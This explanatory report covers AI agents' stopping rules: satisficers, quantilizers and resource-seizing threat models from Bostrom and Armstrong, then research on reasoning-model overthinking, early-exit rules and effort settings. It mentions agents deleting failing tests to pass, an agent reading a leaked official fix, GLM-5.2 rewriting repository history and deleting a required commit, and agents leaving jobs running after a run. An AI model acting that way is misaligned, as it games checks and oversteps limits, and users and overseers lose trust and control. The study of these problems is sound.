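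The pull towards certainty isn't limited to agents that make paperclips. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow used decision theory to ask what an agent would tend to do if its desires were chosen at random, and found a bias towards choices that leave less up to chance. But a bias is much weaker than a rule that always outweighs everything else. An agent would recount forever only if its checks were also free and it had a single goal.

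*Instrumental convergence* recounts a related example from Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT. A machine built to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, might take over all of Earth's resources to build supercomputers. A proof is finite and another computer can check it, so the machine might well stop once it had one. But it might do the harm before then, because a limited goal doesn't limit the means used to reach it. A cap on resources would help in both examples, but a stopping rule that applies only after success would not help with Minsky's machine.

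### Stopping at a set probability

An obvious fix is to let the agent stop once it is, say, 99 percent sure. In the numerical example, it would then stop after one recount. The agent's stopping rule has to change, not just its goal. If the agent still tries to maximize the probability that the number is close enough to a million, it will keep counting, as Bostrom's example with the range shows.

A rule like this depends on the agent's probabilities being roughly right. An overconfident agent would stop before the first recount. But if an unreliable counting machine means the agent can never be more than 98 percent sure, the agent will keep counting or look for more drastic ways to gain the last percentage point. Simon's satisficer would eventually lower its aspiration level, but this agent's threshold is fixed. A developer therefore needs to let the agent stop below the threshold, for example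 by reporting 98 percent and asking the user whether that is enough.

It also matters whether the agent has to reach the threshold once or stay above it. Suppose a developer, worried that a later event might spoil the result, requires the agent never to let its estimate fall below 99 percent. A comment on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), a post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, points out that the agent could meet this requirement by blinding itself or turning itself off. No bad news could then lower its estimate.

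### Charging for resources

If recounts cost anything at all, an agent that maximizes expected value will stop without a threshold. In the example above, it should do three recounts at 5 dollars each, because the fourth is worth only 90 cents. At one cent each, it should do five, and at a millionth of a cent, eleven. Raising the value of success from 10,000 dollars to 10 million would justify only three more recounts at any given price. The conclusion that counting never ends therefore depends on recounts being free.

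But the price must cover everything the agent uses. If it pays for electricity but not for computers it takes from someone else, it has a reason to take them. A charge for harm done to others would deal with this, but is much harder to calculate. Bostrom mentions that penalties for plans with very wide effects could also give the AI a reason to stop. The developer must then decide what counts as an effect, which is difficult because almost anything an agent does has some distant consequences.

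*Superintelligence 12*, a guide for a group reading the book, suggests other ways to make large investments less attractive, including short time horizons and goals that take few resources to achieve. A deadline is a particularly simple option. If the agent must have a million paperclips ready by five o'clock, nothing it does at six can affect whether it succeeded, so it has no reason to keep counting them. It could still do a lot before five. Asking for the paperclips "as soon as possible" doesn't have the same effect, because an agent that has delivered them could still spend years confirming that it did.

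One reader in the group proposed limiting the energy an agent can use, including the energy used by everything under its control, but wasn't sure how much safety this would add. If the limit held, it would prevent Minsky's machine from taking over the planet. But an agent with no penalty for using energy might still use all the energy it is allowed, for the same reason that Bostrom's agent keeps counting. A limit works best together with a penalty, so that the agent usually stops well before it reaches the limit.

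### A satisficer that builds a maximizer

An agent that stops at "good enough" might still choose a dangerous way to get there. Bostrom considers an AI that accepts the first plan with at least a 95 percent chance of success. Building one paperclip factory might qualify, but so might turning all available resources into paperclip factories and inspection equipment. If the AI thinks of the extreme plan first, it has no reason to keep looking for a gentler one.

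Armstrong argues that one plan of this kind is always easy to find for an AI that can change its own program. Let U be the quantity the AI cares about, such as the number of paperclips. Then

E(U if an agent maximizes U) ≥ E(U if an agent satisfices U)

because the maximizer always takes the action with the highest expected U, while the satisficer sometimes doesn't. If a satisficer can reach its target at all, it can therefore reach it by turning into a maximizer. When the ordinary plan is complicated and rewriting itself is simple, the rewrite may be the easier option. Armstrong concludes that we should treat satisficers as about as dangerous as maximizers unless something reliably prevents them from doing this.

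One of the readers supplied an example in which rewriting is supposedly the only solution. A contestant on a game show wants to win at least nine paperclips on average. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses them she gets ten. As a satisficer, she would accept the nine, so her average would be 8.5, which misses the target. As a maximizer, she would refuse and average exactly nine, so she should become a maximizer before the toss. But she could also reach her target by committing to refuse the first offer, without changing anything else about how she makes decisions. An agent that chooses a complete plan at the start would refuse the nine anyway.

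The argument also depends on what the satisficer is trying to get enough of. Suppose it wants the *expected number* of paperclips to be at least nine. It would accept a one-in-ten chance of 100 paperclips and otherwise none, because the expected number is ten. Suppose instead that it counts every result above nine as nine and maximizes the average. The gamble is then worth only 0.9, so the agent would much prefer nine paperclips for certain. Several readers thought this was the better definition of a satisficer. But Armstrong had already noted that such an agent is a maximizer with a limited goal, so it might obsessively count the paperclips it has.

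An agent that stops once it is 99 percent sure of having at least nine paperclips rejects the gamble and doesn't count forever. But it may still accept any plan that gets it to 99 percent, including a harmful one.

Armstrong's title is therefore too strong. As some readers pointed out, a satisficer that can reach its target by ordinary means has no reason to prefer becoming a maximizer. But it has no reason to avoid becoming one either, so what it does depends on which sufficient plan it considers first, and the "good enough" criterion doesn't determine that order. A satisficer could also build a separate maximizer to do the job and then stop while the maximizer keeps running. Anyone who wants an agent's work to end has to make sure that whatever the agent started ends too.

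### Quantilizers

In 2015, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to choose between sufficient plans and called an agent that uses it a quantilizer. MIRI's announcement of her paper (2015) illustrates the problem with maximizing using the example of an agent told to win money on the stock market. If the agent maximizes its winnings, it ignores whether it causes a crash, because nobody included avoiding one in its goal.

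A quantilizer starts from a range of ordinary actions and how common each is, such as what people doing the same job would do. It ranks the actions by how well they should achieve the goal, and then picks at random from the top share, q, instead of taking the best. If q is a tenth, every action in the top tenth becomes ten times as likely as before, and the rest are ruled out. No action can become more than ten times as likely, so

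expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from an ordinary action

Suppose one in a million ordinary plans for making paperclips does a million dollars' worth of damage and the others do none, so the average damage is one dollar per plan. Even if all the harmful plans are in the top tenth, the quantilizer's average damage is ten dollars. A maximizer always takes the top plan, so if that plan is harmful, the maximizer does a million dollars' worth of damage every time. The ten-dollar limit holds even if the developer doesn't know which plans are harmful, which makes it more useful than a list of forbidden actions.

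The result is somewhat worse, but the difference can be small. If the quality of ordinary plans is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average is 0.5 and the top tenth averages 0.95. Using the top thousandth instead raises that average by only about 0.05, to 0.9995, but raises the bound on harm from ten times the ordinary level to a thousand times.

Quantilizing should also prevent the endless counting, if ordinary people would stop. If most people would count the paperclips once or twice, and one plan in a million involves counting forever, the quantilizer picks such a plan at most once in a hundred thousand tries.

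The guarantee depends on the ordinary actions it starts from. Allowing ten times their expected harm may be acceptable if that harm is small, but not if it is large. If people have never done the task, it may also be unclear what the ordinary actions are, and if none of them works, the quantilizer will fail too.

Long tasks create another difficulty, because the limit on risk loosens with each step the agent quantilizes separately. Suppose harm occurs only if an agent takes two unusual steps in a row, each with a chance of one in a hundred, so that the ordinary risk is one in 10,000. If the agent quantilizes each step separately with q at a tenth, each chance can rise to one in ten, and the combined risk can rise a hundredfold to one in a hundred. With ten steps, the limit would be ten billion times the ordinary risk, which is no protection. To keep the tenfold limit, the agent has to rank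 complete plans and quantilize over those.

Best-of-N sampling is close to a quantilizer. The chosen answer must be among the N answers drawn, so a given bad answer is at most N times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a single draw. A small N therefore limits how far a flawed score can mislead the agent, and it also saves money.

### How far this applies to language-model agents

Bostrom and Armstrong were writing about hypothetical agents that pursue a fixed goal by calculating the consequences of their actions. Agents built from language models match some of their assumptions better than others:

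| Assumption | Does it fit present agents? |
|---|---|
| The agent can't be certain that it has succeeded | Yes. A program can pass every test and still contain a fault |
| Checking costs the agent nothing | Often. The user pays for the tokens, and the model may have no reason to save them |
| Another check always helps | No. The model may repeat its mistake or replace a right answer with a wrong one |
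| The agent does whatever most increases the chance of success | Only loosely. Training rewards success, but the model doesn't work out the best of all possible plans |
| The agent has no limit on time or resources | Usually not. The harness can end the run, and permissions restrict what the agent can use |
| The agent accepts any plan that meets the standard | Sometimes. It depends on which plans training has made likely |

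The paperclip argument depends mostly on the assumption that an agent maximizes its chance of success, and that assumption describes AI agents poorly. An agent that repairs a program and sees the tests pass will usually report the result, though it could run them again. It has learned from people who stop at that point and from training that rewarded finished work. An agent that goes on too long may be repeating a habit or may not have recognized that it was done, so its behavior doesn't show that it is trying to remove all doubt.

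The assumption that checks are free fits much better and is also the easiest to change. If a model's training and instructions give no weight to the tokens it uses, even the smallest benefit is reason enough for another check. The recount example suggests that a small, rough penalty for using tokens can prevent endless checking, although it may still allow several more checks than the user would want.

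Armstrong's objection also applies, in a more ordinary form, to present agents. If a user asks for a program that passes its tests, deleting the failing tests is a sufficient plan. Neither lowering the standard nor stopping the agent sooner would make this plan less attractive. The user has to rule such plans out, or the developer has to make them unlikely through training. An agent can also finish its turn while a scheduled job or another agent it started keeps running, so a harness that ends a run should end those too.

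A reader in the *Superintelligence* group thought the whole problem could be solved simply by telling the AI to make ten paperclips "and then do nothing", without disturbing the rest of the world. The reader argued that an AI that couldn't understand this couldn't understand "make ten paperclips" either. In 2014 this seemed to miss the point, because developers expected to have to write the goal in mathematical form. It is a better suggestion for language models, which take instructions in plain English, but a model can understand an instruction and still not follow it.

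For the same reason, it helps to ask for particular checks instead of certainty. An agent told to "make sure there are exactly a million" never reaches a point where it has clearly done enough. If it is told to "count them twice, and report both figures if they differ", it can stop once it has done that, and the harness can confirm from its own record of tool calls that the agent counted twice.

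## How long a reasoning model should think before answering

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, together called a trace, before it answers. It closes the trace with an end-of-thinking marker, then writes the answer. The steps help because the model can read its earlier results while it works out later ones. They also cost money, since providers usually bill the trace as output.

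Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, give a simple example. The ages of Darrell and Allen are in the ratio 7 to 11 and add up to 162. How old will Allen be in ten years? The open model Qwen3-32B wrote 1,060 tokens of reasoning about this. To find out what it would have answered earlier, the researchers cut copies of the trace at several points, added the end marker and asked for the answer:

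| Tokens of reasoning | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

The right answer is 109, and 99 is Allen's present age. The model had reached 109 by token 512 and spent the second half of the trace confirming it. A good stopping rule would have stopped the trace at token 512, but it would have needed to distinguish the repeated 109 from the repeated 99.

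### Accuracy against length

Research on this question goes back to 2024, when Charlie Snell and colleagues studied repeated sampling and self-correction. According to *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025), they proposed a strategy for allocating test-time compute where it helps most. *s1* (2025) then popularized budget forcing, a crude way to control the length of a model's reasoning. The program adds the word "Wait" to keep the model going if it starts to finish too early, and inserts the end marker if it reaches the limit. Accuracy rose with reasoning length but eventually flattened out.

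In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Xingyu Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models wrote tens or even hundreds of times as much as ordinary models on trivial problems, for little gain, according to *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026). *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) tested 53 models on 14 basic tasks. The reasoning models wrote about 18 times as many tokens and were sometimes less accurate.

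Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, used budget forcing to measure the whole curve. They tested two open models with 32 billion parameters on 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, at budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. They also scored each budget t with a formula that charges for compute:

U(t) = accuracy − λ × t/16,000

Here λ is the penalty, in accuracy, for using the full 16,000 tokens. The table shows the results for the better model, DeepSeek-R1-32B. The last two columns are calculated from its accuracies.

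| Budget | Accuracy | Gain per extra 500 tokens | Score when λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% | | 26.6 |
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 3.2 | 31.6 |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 2.2 | 34.0 |
| 6,000 | 50.2% | 0.9 | 31.5 |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 0.9 | 28.8 |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 0.3 | 18.3 |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | −0.1 | 4.9 |

When λ, the penalty on token use, is 0.5, the paper recommends stopping near 6,000 tokens. This uses half the compute needed to reach peak accuracy and lowers accuracy by about 6 points. But the accuracies it reports show that stopping at 4,000 tokens is better. The penalty is 1.6 points per 500 tokens, so the model should continue while another 500 tokens add 2.2 points of accuracy and stop when they add only 0.9. As with any performance profile, the best stopping point depends on the size of the penalty.

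The diminishing returns are clear, but the evidence that accuracy eventually falls is weaker. The 0.9-point drop after 12,000 tokens is about half a problem out of 60. On GPQA Diamond, the set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 55.6 percent at 10,000 tokens to 53.1 percent at 16,000, a difference of about five questions.

A stopping rule needs to account for how hard the problem is. On a set of mathematics problems graded by difficulty, the best thinking budget was about 1,000 tokens for the easiest level and 7,500 for the hardest. A single limit will therefore be too high for some problems and too low for others.

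Zhou, Ling and colleagues also tried stopping each trace when it showed signs of trouble, including words like "actually", a changing intermediate answer or falling confidence. They report that this kept 97 percent of peak accuracy with 60 percent of the compute, but they give few details of the rule. A plain cut-off at 8,000 tokens keeps 96 percent of peak accuracy with two thirds of the tokens used at the peak, so most of the saving may be possible without detecting signs of trouble.

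### How often a model abandons a correct answer

Some models reach a right answer and then change it to a wrong one. In one AIME problem, DeepSeek-R1-32B had the correct count of 220 at 4,000 tokens. By 8,000 it had changed the answer to 198, after reasoning that it might have counted some cases twice. Zhou, Ling and colleagues read 80 cases in which a right answer became wrong. In 54 the model explicitly reconsidered and rejected the right answer, in 16 it made a mistake while trying another method, and in 10 its reasoning became repetitive and unfocused.

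Their counts of such changes are less reliable. They report 43 changes from wrong to right after 8,000 tokens and 61 from right to wrong, a net loss of 18 problems out of 60. That would lower accuracy by 30 points, but accuracy rose by about one point between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens.

A better estimate comes from Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*. Without looking at how each trace ended, they chose 379 points at which a small model (1.5 billion parameters) had the right answer to a mathematics problem, then let the model continue four times from each point. Accuracy fell by 3.6 points on average. The model kept the right answer all four times in 348 cases, and a few problems accounted for most of the losses.

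They also explain why other studies can make long reasoning look worse than it is. Suppose three of four traces currently have the right answer, and two of those three finish. Accuracy among the traces still running falls from 75 to 50 percent, although no answer has changed. In a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy among unfinished traces fell by 4.4 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The traces that kept running improved by 20 points, but accuracy dropped by 24.4 points because easy problems finished and left the group.

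This criticism doesn't apply to the AIME table above, because budget forcing uses the same 60 problems at every length. But forcing also pushes a model past the point where it would have stopped. To check whether this caused the decline, Zhou, Ling and colleagues looked at traces that were long without forcing and found lower accuracy among the longest. That comparison, though, mixes up length and difficulty, since a model tends to write more about problems it finds hard.

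Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, report much larger losses from overthinking. They call extra reasoning verbose if the model keeps the right answer and harmful if it doesn't. They asked for an answer after every line of the trace, then calculated how accurate the model would be if each trace were stopped at its first right answer. Qwen3's accuracy would rise from 55.8 to 77.9 percent on GPQA and from 58.3 to 91.7 percent on AIME problems. Zhou, Rong and Lin found that perfect stopping would add only about two points.

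Part of the difference probably comes from how often the researchers checked for a right answer. GPQA has four options per question, and a model that guessed at random four times would hit the right one at least once in 68 percent of cases. Checking more than a hundred lines allows many lucky guesses, while Zhou, Rong and Lin checked only every 512 tokens. Luck doesn't explain the AIME results well, because answers there are whole numbers up to 999, so the disagreement isn't fully resolved. Nobody can stop at the first right answer without already knowing it, so the two-point figure is a more realistic guide to the accuracy that better stopping could add, at least for small models on mathematics. The main benefit would be using fewer tokens, 39 percent fewer in the same test.

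The risk of losing a correct answer also depends on the subject. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often later attempts on the same trace were wrong after an earlier one had been right. For one 8-billion-parameter model, the rate was below 2 percent on competition mathematics, 18 percent on programming and 21 percent on a test of factual accuracy. The factual test has only two possible answers, so some of its early correct answers were probably guesses.

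### Four kinds of early exit

An early-exit method pauses at set points in the reasoning trace, computes a signal that the answer is ready, and compares it with a threshold. If the signal passes, the program inserts the end marker and the model answers. Otherwise the model keeps reasoning. Researchers have tried four main kinds of signal.

**Confidence.** The program prompts the model for a trial answer and checks the probability of each token in it. A common measure is the geometric mean of these probabilities. If a two-token answer has probabilities of 0.99 and 0.93, the mean is 0.96, which passes a threshold of 0.95. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) adds a lower threshold that rises during the trace. If confidence fluctuates and falls below this lower threshold, the program stops work on the question, which saves tokens on problems the model is unlikely to solve.

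Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and it is zero when the model is certain. One method adds the end-of-thinking marker, measures the entropy of the next token, and stops the model's thinking once that entropy levels off. This takes less compute than writing a trial answer. It can also stop the model while it is still unsure, if more thinking no longer changes how unsure it is.

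Under an **agreement** rule, the program stops when several trial answers in a row match. In the question about Allen's age, requiring two matching answers would have stopped the model at token 128 with the wrong answer, 99. Requiring three would have stopped it at token 1,024 and saved almost nothing. When Caldarella and colleagues required five unchanged answers, traces shrank by about half, but accuracy fell from 66.5 to 64.3 percent, and the share of questions on which a model lost a correct answer rose from 10 to 18 percent.

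**Learned stopping.** Developers can also train a classifier on traces with known answers. *TERMINATOR* (2026) trains one to predict, at each position, whether the final answer has already appeared. Training it to find the exact stopping point would be harder, because a 32,000-token trace has only one such point, and a classifier that always output "continue" would be right at almost every position.

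Simple stopping rules often end reasoning too early. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) applied two common rules to complete reasoning traces from five models on five benchmarks. At the first point where the rule would have stopped the model, the trial answer was wrong in 44 percent of cases when the rule required 95 percent confidence, and in 64 percent when it required three matching answers. The models would have answered some of those questions wrong anyway, so stopping early did not cause all of these errors.

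A deeper problem is that these signals measure only part of what the decision needs. Let a be the probability that the current answer is right, and b the probability that the answer will be right if the model finishes. Continuing is worthwhile only if

b − a > price per token × expected number of further tokens

Zhou, Rong and Lin describe two reasoning traces that each have a 50 percent chance of ending with the right answer. In the first, the current answer is 75 percent likely to be right, so the model should stop. In the second, the current answer is only 25 percent likely to be right, so the model should continue if tokens are cheap. A classifier that predicts only the final result can't tell the two traces apart.

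Looking only at the current answer can fail too. The same researchers took 90 points where the small model had the right answer and inserted a sentence into its reasoning that falsely reported an error and gave a wrong answer. The model was right 32 percent of the time when it had to answer immediately and 94 percent of the time when it could continue reasoning.

### When learning to stop pays

Most studies compare early exit with letting the model finish. Dong and colleagues also compare it with the simplest alternative, cutting every trace at the same length. They tested four open models on five benchmarks, in 15 combinations, and counted the tokens used for trial answers. Each method could lose at most 5 percent of questions, meaning ones the model would have got right if it had finished.

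Rules based on a single signal saved less than a fixed cut-off in 13 of the 15 combinations, even when the researchers could choose among four such rules. If a signal sometimes indicates high confidence in a wrong answer, the rule needs a very strict threshold to stay within the 5 percent limit, and then it rarely stops reasoning early.

The learned rule combines eight features, including the current length, confidence, agreement between trial answers and the frequency of words such as "wait". It checks the trace at up to 14 points. On average it saved 22.7 percent of tokens, against 20.5 percent for the fixed cut-off. With the two Qwen3 models on mathematics, it saved 10 to 17 percentage points more than the cut-off. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, it saved 4 to 14 points less.

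The learned rule works better when a model gets most questions right but needs very different amounts of reasoning for them. On GPQA Diamond, one in ten of the right answers settled only after about 6,000 to 7,500 tokens. A fixed cut-off has to allow for these late answers, so it saved less than 5 percent. The learned rule could stop sooner on other questions and saved 11 to 19 percent.

The fixed cut-off gains on questions the model would get wrong anyway, because shortening the reasoning on them can't lose a right answer. On MMLU-Pro, these questions made up 18 to 41 percent of the total. The learned rule lets the model keep reasoning on many of them because it stops only after a reassuring signal. The researchers reduced this problem by training the rule to predict whether stopping would lose a right answer, instead of whether the current answer was right. On Qwen3 mathematics, this change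 increased the savings by 4 to 10 points.

The way providers charge can reverse the result. A developer who runs the model can let each trial answer reuse the work already stored in memory. Through an outside provider, the program may have to send the whole trace again for each trial answer and once more to resume the reasoning. These are the savings for Qwen3-32B when each re-sent token costs a quarter as much as a generated one:

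| Questions | How the model runs | Fixed cut-off | Learned rule, 14 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | Reuses stored work | 33.6% | 50.6% |
| School mathematics | Pays to send the trace again | 23.6% | 0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Reuses stored work | 33.4% | 19.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | Pays to send the trace again | 25.5% | 0% |

Checking less often helps when each check uses a lot of compute. On the school mathematics problems, choosing between a fixed cut-off and learned rules with fewer checks brought the saving back to 25 percent.

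Neither method transfers well to new tasks. When Dong and colleagues set a rule on one benchmark and used it on another, both the fixed cut-off and the learned rule exceeded the 5 percent limit in 18 of 44 cases. A cut-off chosen for school mathematics lost 22.6 percent of questions on harder mathematics. Setting the rule again on the new task fixed this, but that takes at least 59 questions with known answers, because a rule with a true loss rate of 5 percent would have just under a 5 percent chance of showing no losses in 59 questions.

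Nguyen and colleagues compared ten published methods on five open models and also found that none was best overall. Most methods failed most often by stopping before the model had reached a reliable answer. One small model answered 52.4 percent of factual questions correctly with no reasoning and 56.9 percent with full reasoning, but only 46.5 percent when a confidence rule decided when to stop. Inserting the end marker also doesn't always stop the reasoning. In nearly half of that model's earliest exits, the answer contained signs that the model was still working on the problem.

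Even when a shortened trace led to the right answer, an AI judge usually rated it as weaker support for the answer than a full trace. This matters little if a user only needs the answer, but more if someone has to check the reasoning.

A fixed cut-off tested on real examples is probably the best starting point for a developer. A learned rule is worth adding if it saves more money on the same examples, at the prices the developer will pay.

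### Leaving a good idea too soon

A model can also write a long trace without thinking any one idea through, which researchers call underthinking. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which wrong answers used 225 percent more tokens than right ones and changed approach 418 percent more often. On those figures, the model spent about a third fewer tokens on each approach when it answered wrongly.

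Hard problems could explain some of this, since they produce both more errors and more false starts. But *SteadyThought* (2026) reports that, early in their reasoning, models often find a line of thought that could lead to the right answer and then keep switching away from it. A larger budget may only allow more switches, and an early exit could stop the model while it is pursuing a worse idea.

One remedy for switching between ideas too often is to make words that signal a change of direction less likely, but this also prevents useful changes. *SteadyThought* instead finds a point where the model switched and makes it follow its previous idea through to an answer without switching again. Training then encourages the model to stay with promising ideas while leaving it free to drop bad ones. An agent fixing a program could similarly test its current explanation of a fault before moving to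 another.

### Results from frontier models

Most of the evidence so far comes from open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, which may behave differently from the leading models. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* compared 2025 models and found that open models used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones, and up to 10 times as many on simple factual questions.

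*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) built tasks designed to provoke overthinking, on which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer. Techzine's *Thinking too long makes AI models dumber* reports that this affected models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. On more ordinary tasks in 2026, longer reasoning usually helped, but how much it helped varied greatly.

*SciResearch-Eval* (2026), a test of scientific judgement, found that Claude 5.5 models improved steeply as they reasoned more. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the default performance of OpenAI's Astra only at its two highest settings, where it wrote 14 to 23 times as many tokens. Some other models gained nothing from longer reasoning, and Qwen3.8 reasoned at length but scored poorly.

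On *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of how reliably models answer basic questions, the same Opus model gained only 2 points, well within the margin of error, when its average reasoning grew from 252 to 5,162 tokens. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash falls in between. *Exstill* (2026) cites figures showing that its average score on eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 67.1 to 76.3 percent when it used about 2.5 times as many tokens.

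Extra reasoning adds least when a model is already good at the task. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), models had to pick the right meaning of a word in context. Moving from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting raised GPT-5.5's score from 95.0 to 95.6 percent and that of the much weaker GPT-5 Nano from 77.0 to 84.3. Grok 4.3's score fell from 93.1 to 92.9, a difference too small to count as evidence of harm.

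These tests compare separate runs at different settings, so they can't show whether a model had the right answer earlier and abandoned it. Checking that requires cutting off the reasoning trace partway and having the model answer from there. Many early-exit rules also need token probabilities or the model's internal states. Developers have this access with open models, but users of closed models usually have to rely on the effort setting.

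## Effort settings and what they change

A user who can't interrupt a closed model's reasoning can still tell the model how hard to work. Anthropic's effort setting has five levels: low, medium, high, extra-high and max. It applies to everything the model writes, including reasoning, tool calls and replies, so it affects agents even when their reasoning is off. At lower levels, Claude models tend to make fewer tool calls, combine several operations into one call and start work without explaining the plan. Anthropic warns that Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search or a check, or to stop early, when given a long agent prompt at low effort.

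The model does more work on harder tasks at every effort level, and the setting raises or lowers the baseline. The setting has little effect on the length of Claude Fable 5.2's replies, so a user who wants a shorter report needs to ask for one.

The same effort level doesn't mean the same amount of work on every model. Anthropic recalibrated the levels for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and it describes medium effort on Sonnet 5 as comparable to high effort on Sonnet 4.6. The default level also changed from high on Claude Opus 5 to medium on Opus 5.5, so a developer who doesn't specify a level can lower the effort by upgrading without realizing it. Anthropic therefore advises developers to test the levels again on their own tasks after an upgrade.

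Other companies offer similar controls. OpenAI's setting guides how much a model thinks, with levels that can range from none to max depending on the model. Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* describes a setting for the maximum depth of thinking, whose levels are relative guidelines, not guaranteed token counts. Google's defaults range from minimal for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to high for a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Companies also train these settings in different ways, so users can infer little about one company's "high" setting from another's.

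### The same tasks at different levels

In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Kaiser Sun of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Together AI, gave eight models the same tasks at several effort levels, keeping the prompts and harness fixed. Two benchmarks, 30 AIME mathematics problems and the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond, required only an answer. In the other two, the models worked as agents on 89 terminal tasks (Terminal-Bench) and 44 changes to real software projects (SWE-Bench Pro).

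Models usually solved more tasks at higher effort. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 49 percent of tasks at low effort and 71 percent at extra-high. But models also failed some tasks that they had solved with less effort. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from high to extra-high, it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73. All eight models failed at least one Terminal-Bench task at their highest effort level that they had solved at their lowest.

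These losses may be due to chance, because each agent task ran only once at each level. If an agent has an 80 percent chance of solving each of 89 tasks at either level, there is a 16 percent chance that it solves any given task at the lower level and fails it at the higher one. It will therefore appear to lose about 14 tasks. Sun and colleagues also analyzed 113 programming tasks with four runs at each level, and counted a task as lost only if all four higher-effort runs failed. Some tasks were still lost, but at rates comparable to chance. A user can't count on higher effort to solve everything that lower effort did, but there is no good evidence that it makes particular tasks harder.

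The evidence on cost is stronger. On tasks that a model solved at every effort level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. The increase was usually smaller for agents. Between low and extra-high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost on such tasks rose 2.5-fold on Terminal-Bench and from $0.27 to $1.24 on SWE-Bench Pro. On SWE-Bench Pro, the agent made about 28 model calls instead of 15. Each call sends the run's growing history back to the model, so the charge for reading alone rose from $0.17 to $0.60. Since the lowest level already solved these tasks, the extra money spent at higher levels was wasted.

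Turning reasoning off can also be expensive. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every effort level, it averaged 21.5 calls with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and running it without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much. Thinking briefly before acting apparently saved it a lot of trial and error.

### More checking and more looking up

Higher effort also changed how agents worked. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, an agent could sometimes find the official fix in the project's saved history. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 16 percent of tasks at low effort and 75 percent at extra-high. Sun and colleagues then removed the history and blocked most internet access:

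| GPT-5.6 Sol | Solved at low effort | Solved at extra-high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Official fix available | 61.4% | 77.3% |
| Official fix removed | 59.1% | 59.1% |

When the answers were removed, the benefit of extra effort disappeared. With only 44 tasks, each percentage has a margin of error of roughly 15 points, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed. Some other models clearly did better with more effort even without the answers, such as Kimi K3, which rose from 54.5 to 70.5 percent. A benchmark that leaks its answers will exaggerate how much extra effort helps on new problems, though someone who just wants a fault repaired might be glad that the agent found an existing fix.

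Agents also checked their own work more at higher effort. On Terminal-Bench, Claude Sonnet 5's average number of verification steps rose from 6.6 at the lowest level to 12.3 at the highest on tasks it passed at both, and from 4.3 to 5.5 on tasks it failed at both. The extra checks didn't change the result in either group. When GLM-5.2 had to clean up a code repository, its lower-effort run passed. At maximum effort it did more checking, but it also rewrote the repository's history and deleted a commit that the task's tests required.

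### Where more effort pays

Harder tasks can give a very different picture. Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues (2026), in *Argo-Bench*, simulated a food delivery company with 81 million orders and spread its records across 235 tables. Agents had to complete 210 tasks, such as forecasting costs or banning fraudulent accounts, and a program scored the consequences. These are the average scores out of 100 for five of the 14 models:

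| Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32.6 | 49.6 | 55.5 | 59.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.3 | 45.1 | 47.6 | 51.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19.5 | 25.4 | 40.3 | 51.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.3 | 26.9 | 26.2 | not offered |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 16.7 | 20.2 | 19.7 | 20.7 |

Opus 5.5 nearly doubled its score as effort increased, with diminishing returns. Sonnet 5.5 gained only 6 points from low to medium effort, then 15 and 11 from the next two steps. A developer who tried only the first step would have missed most of the benefit, like an agent that looks only one step ahead. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Muse Spark 1.3 gained almost nothing after medium.

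Each task ran only once per level here too, but an average over 210 tasks is much steadier than a single result. The overall scores are uncertain by at most about 8 points either way, so chance can't explain Opus 5.5's 27-point gain. Results on individual tasks are still erratic. In one search for restaurants colluding on refunds, GPT-6 Astra found all the targets without accusing an innocent restaurant at low and high effort, but not at medium or extra-high.

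In another task, which three models solved only at extra-high effort, agents had to work out which customers were members when the company sent them a discount. GPT-6.1 Sol first relied on the dates in the membership contracts. It then compared its list with one day's orders and found 1,057 that should have carried a member benefit but didn't, so it started again. The contract dates were misleading because the company suspends a member's benefits seven days after a failed payment but doesn't cancel the contract until about two weeks later. Martin writes in Anthropic's cost guidance that "deliberation only helps while there's still evidence to find." Checking the orders helped because they contained evidence that the contract dates did not. Rereading the calculation would probably not have revealed the mistake.

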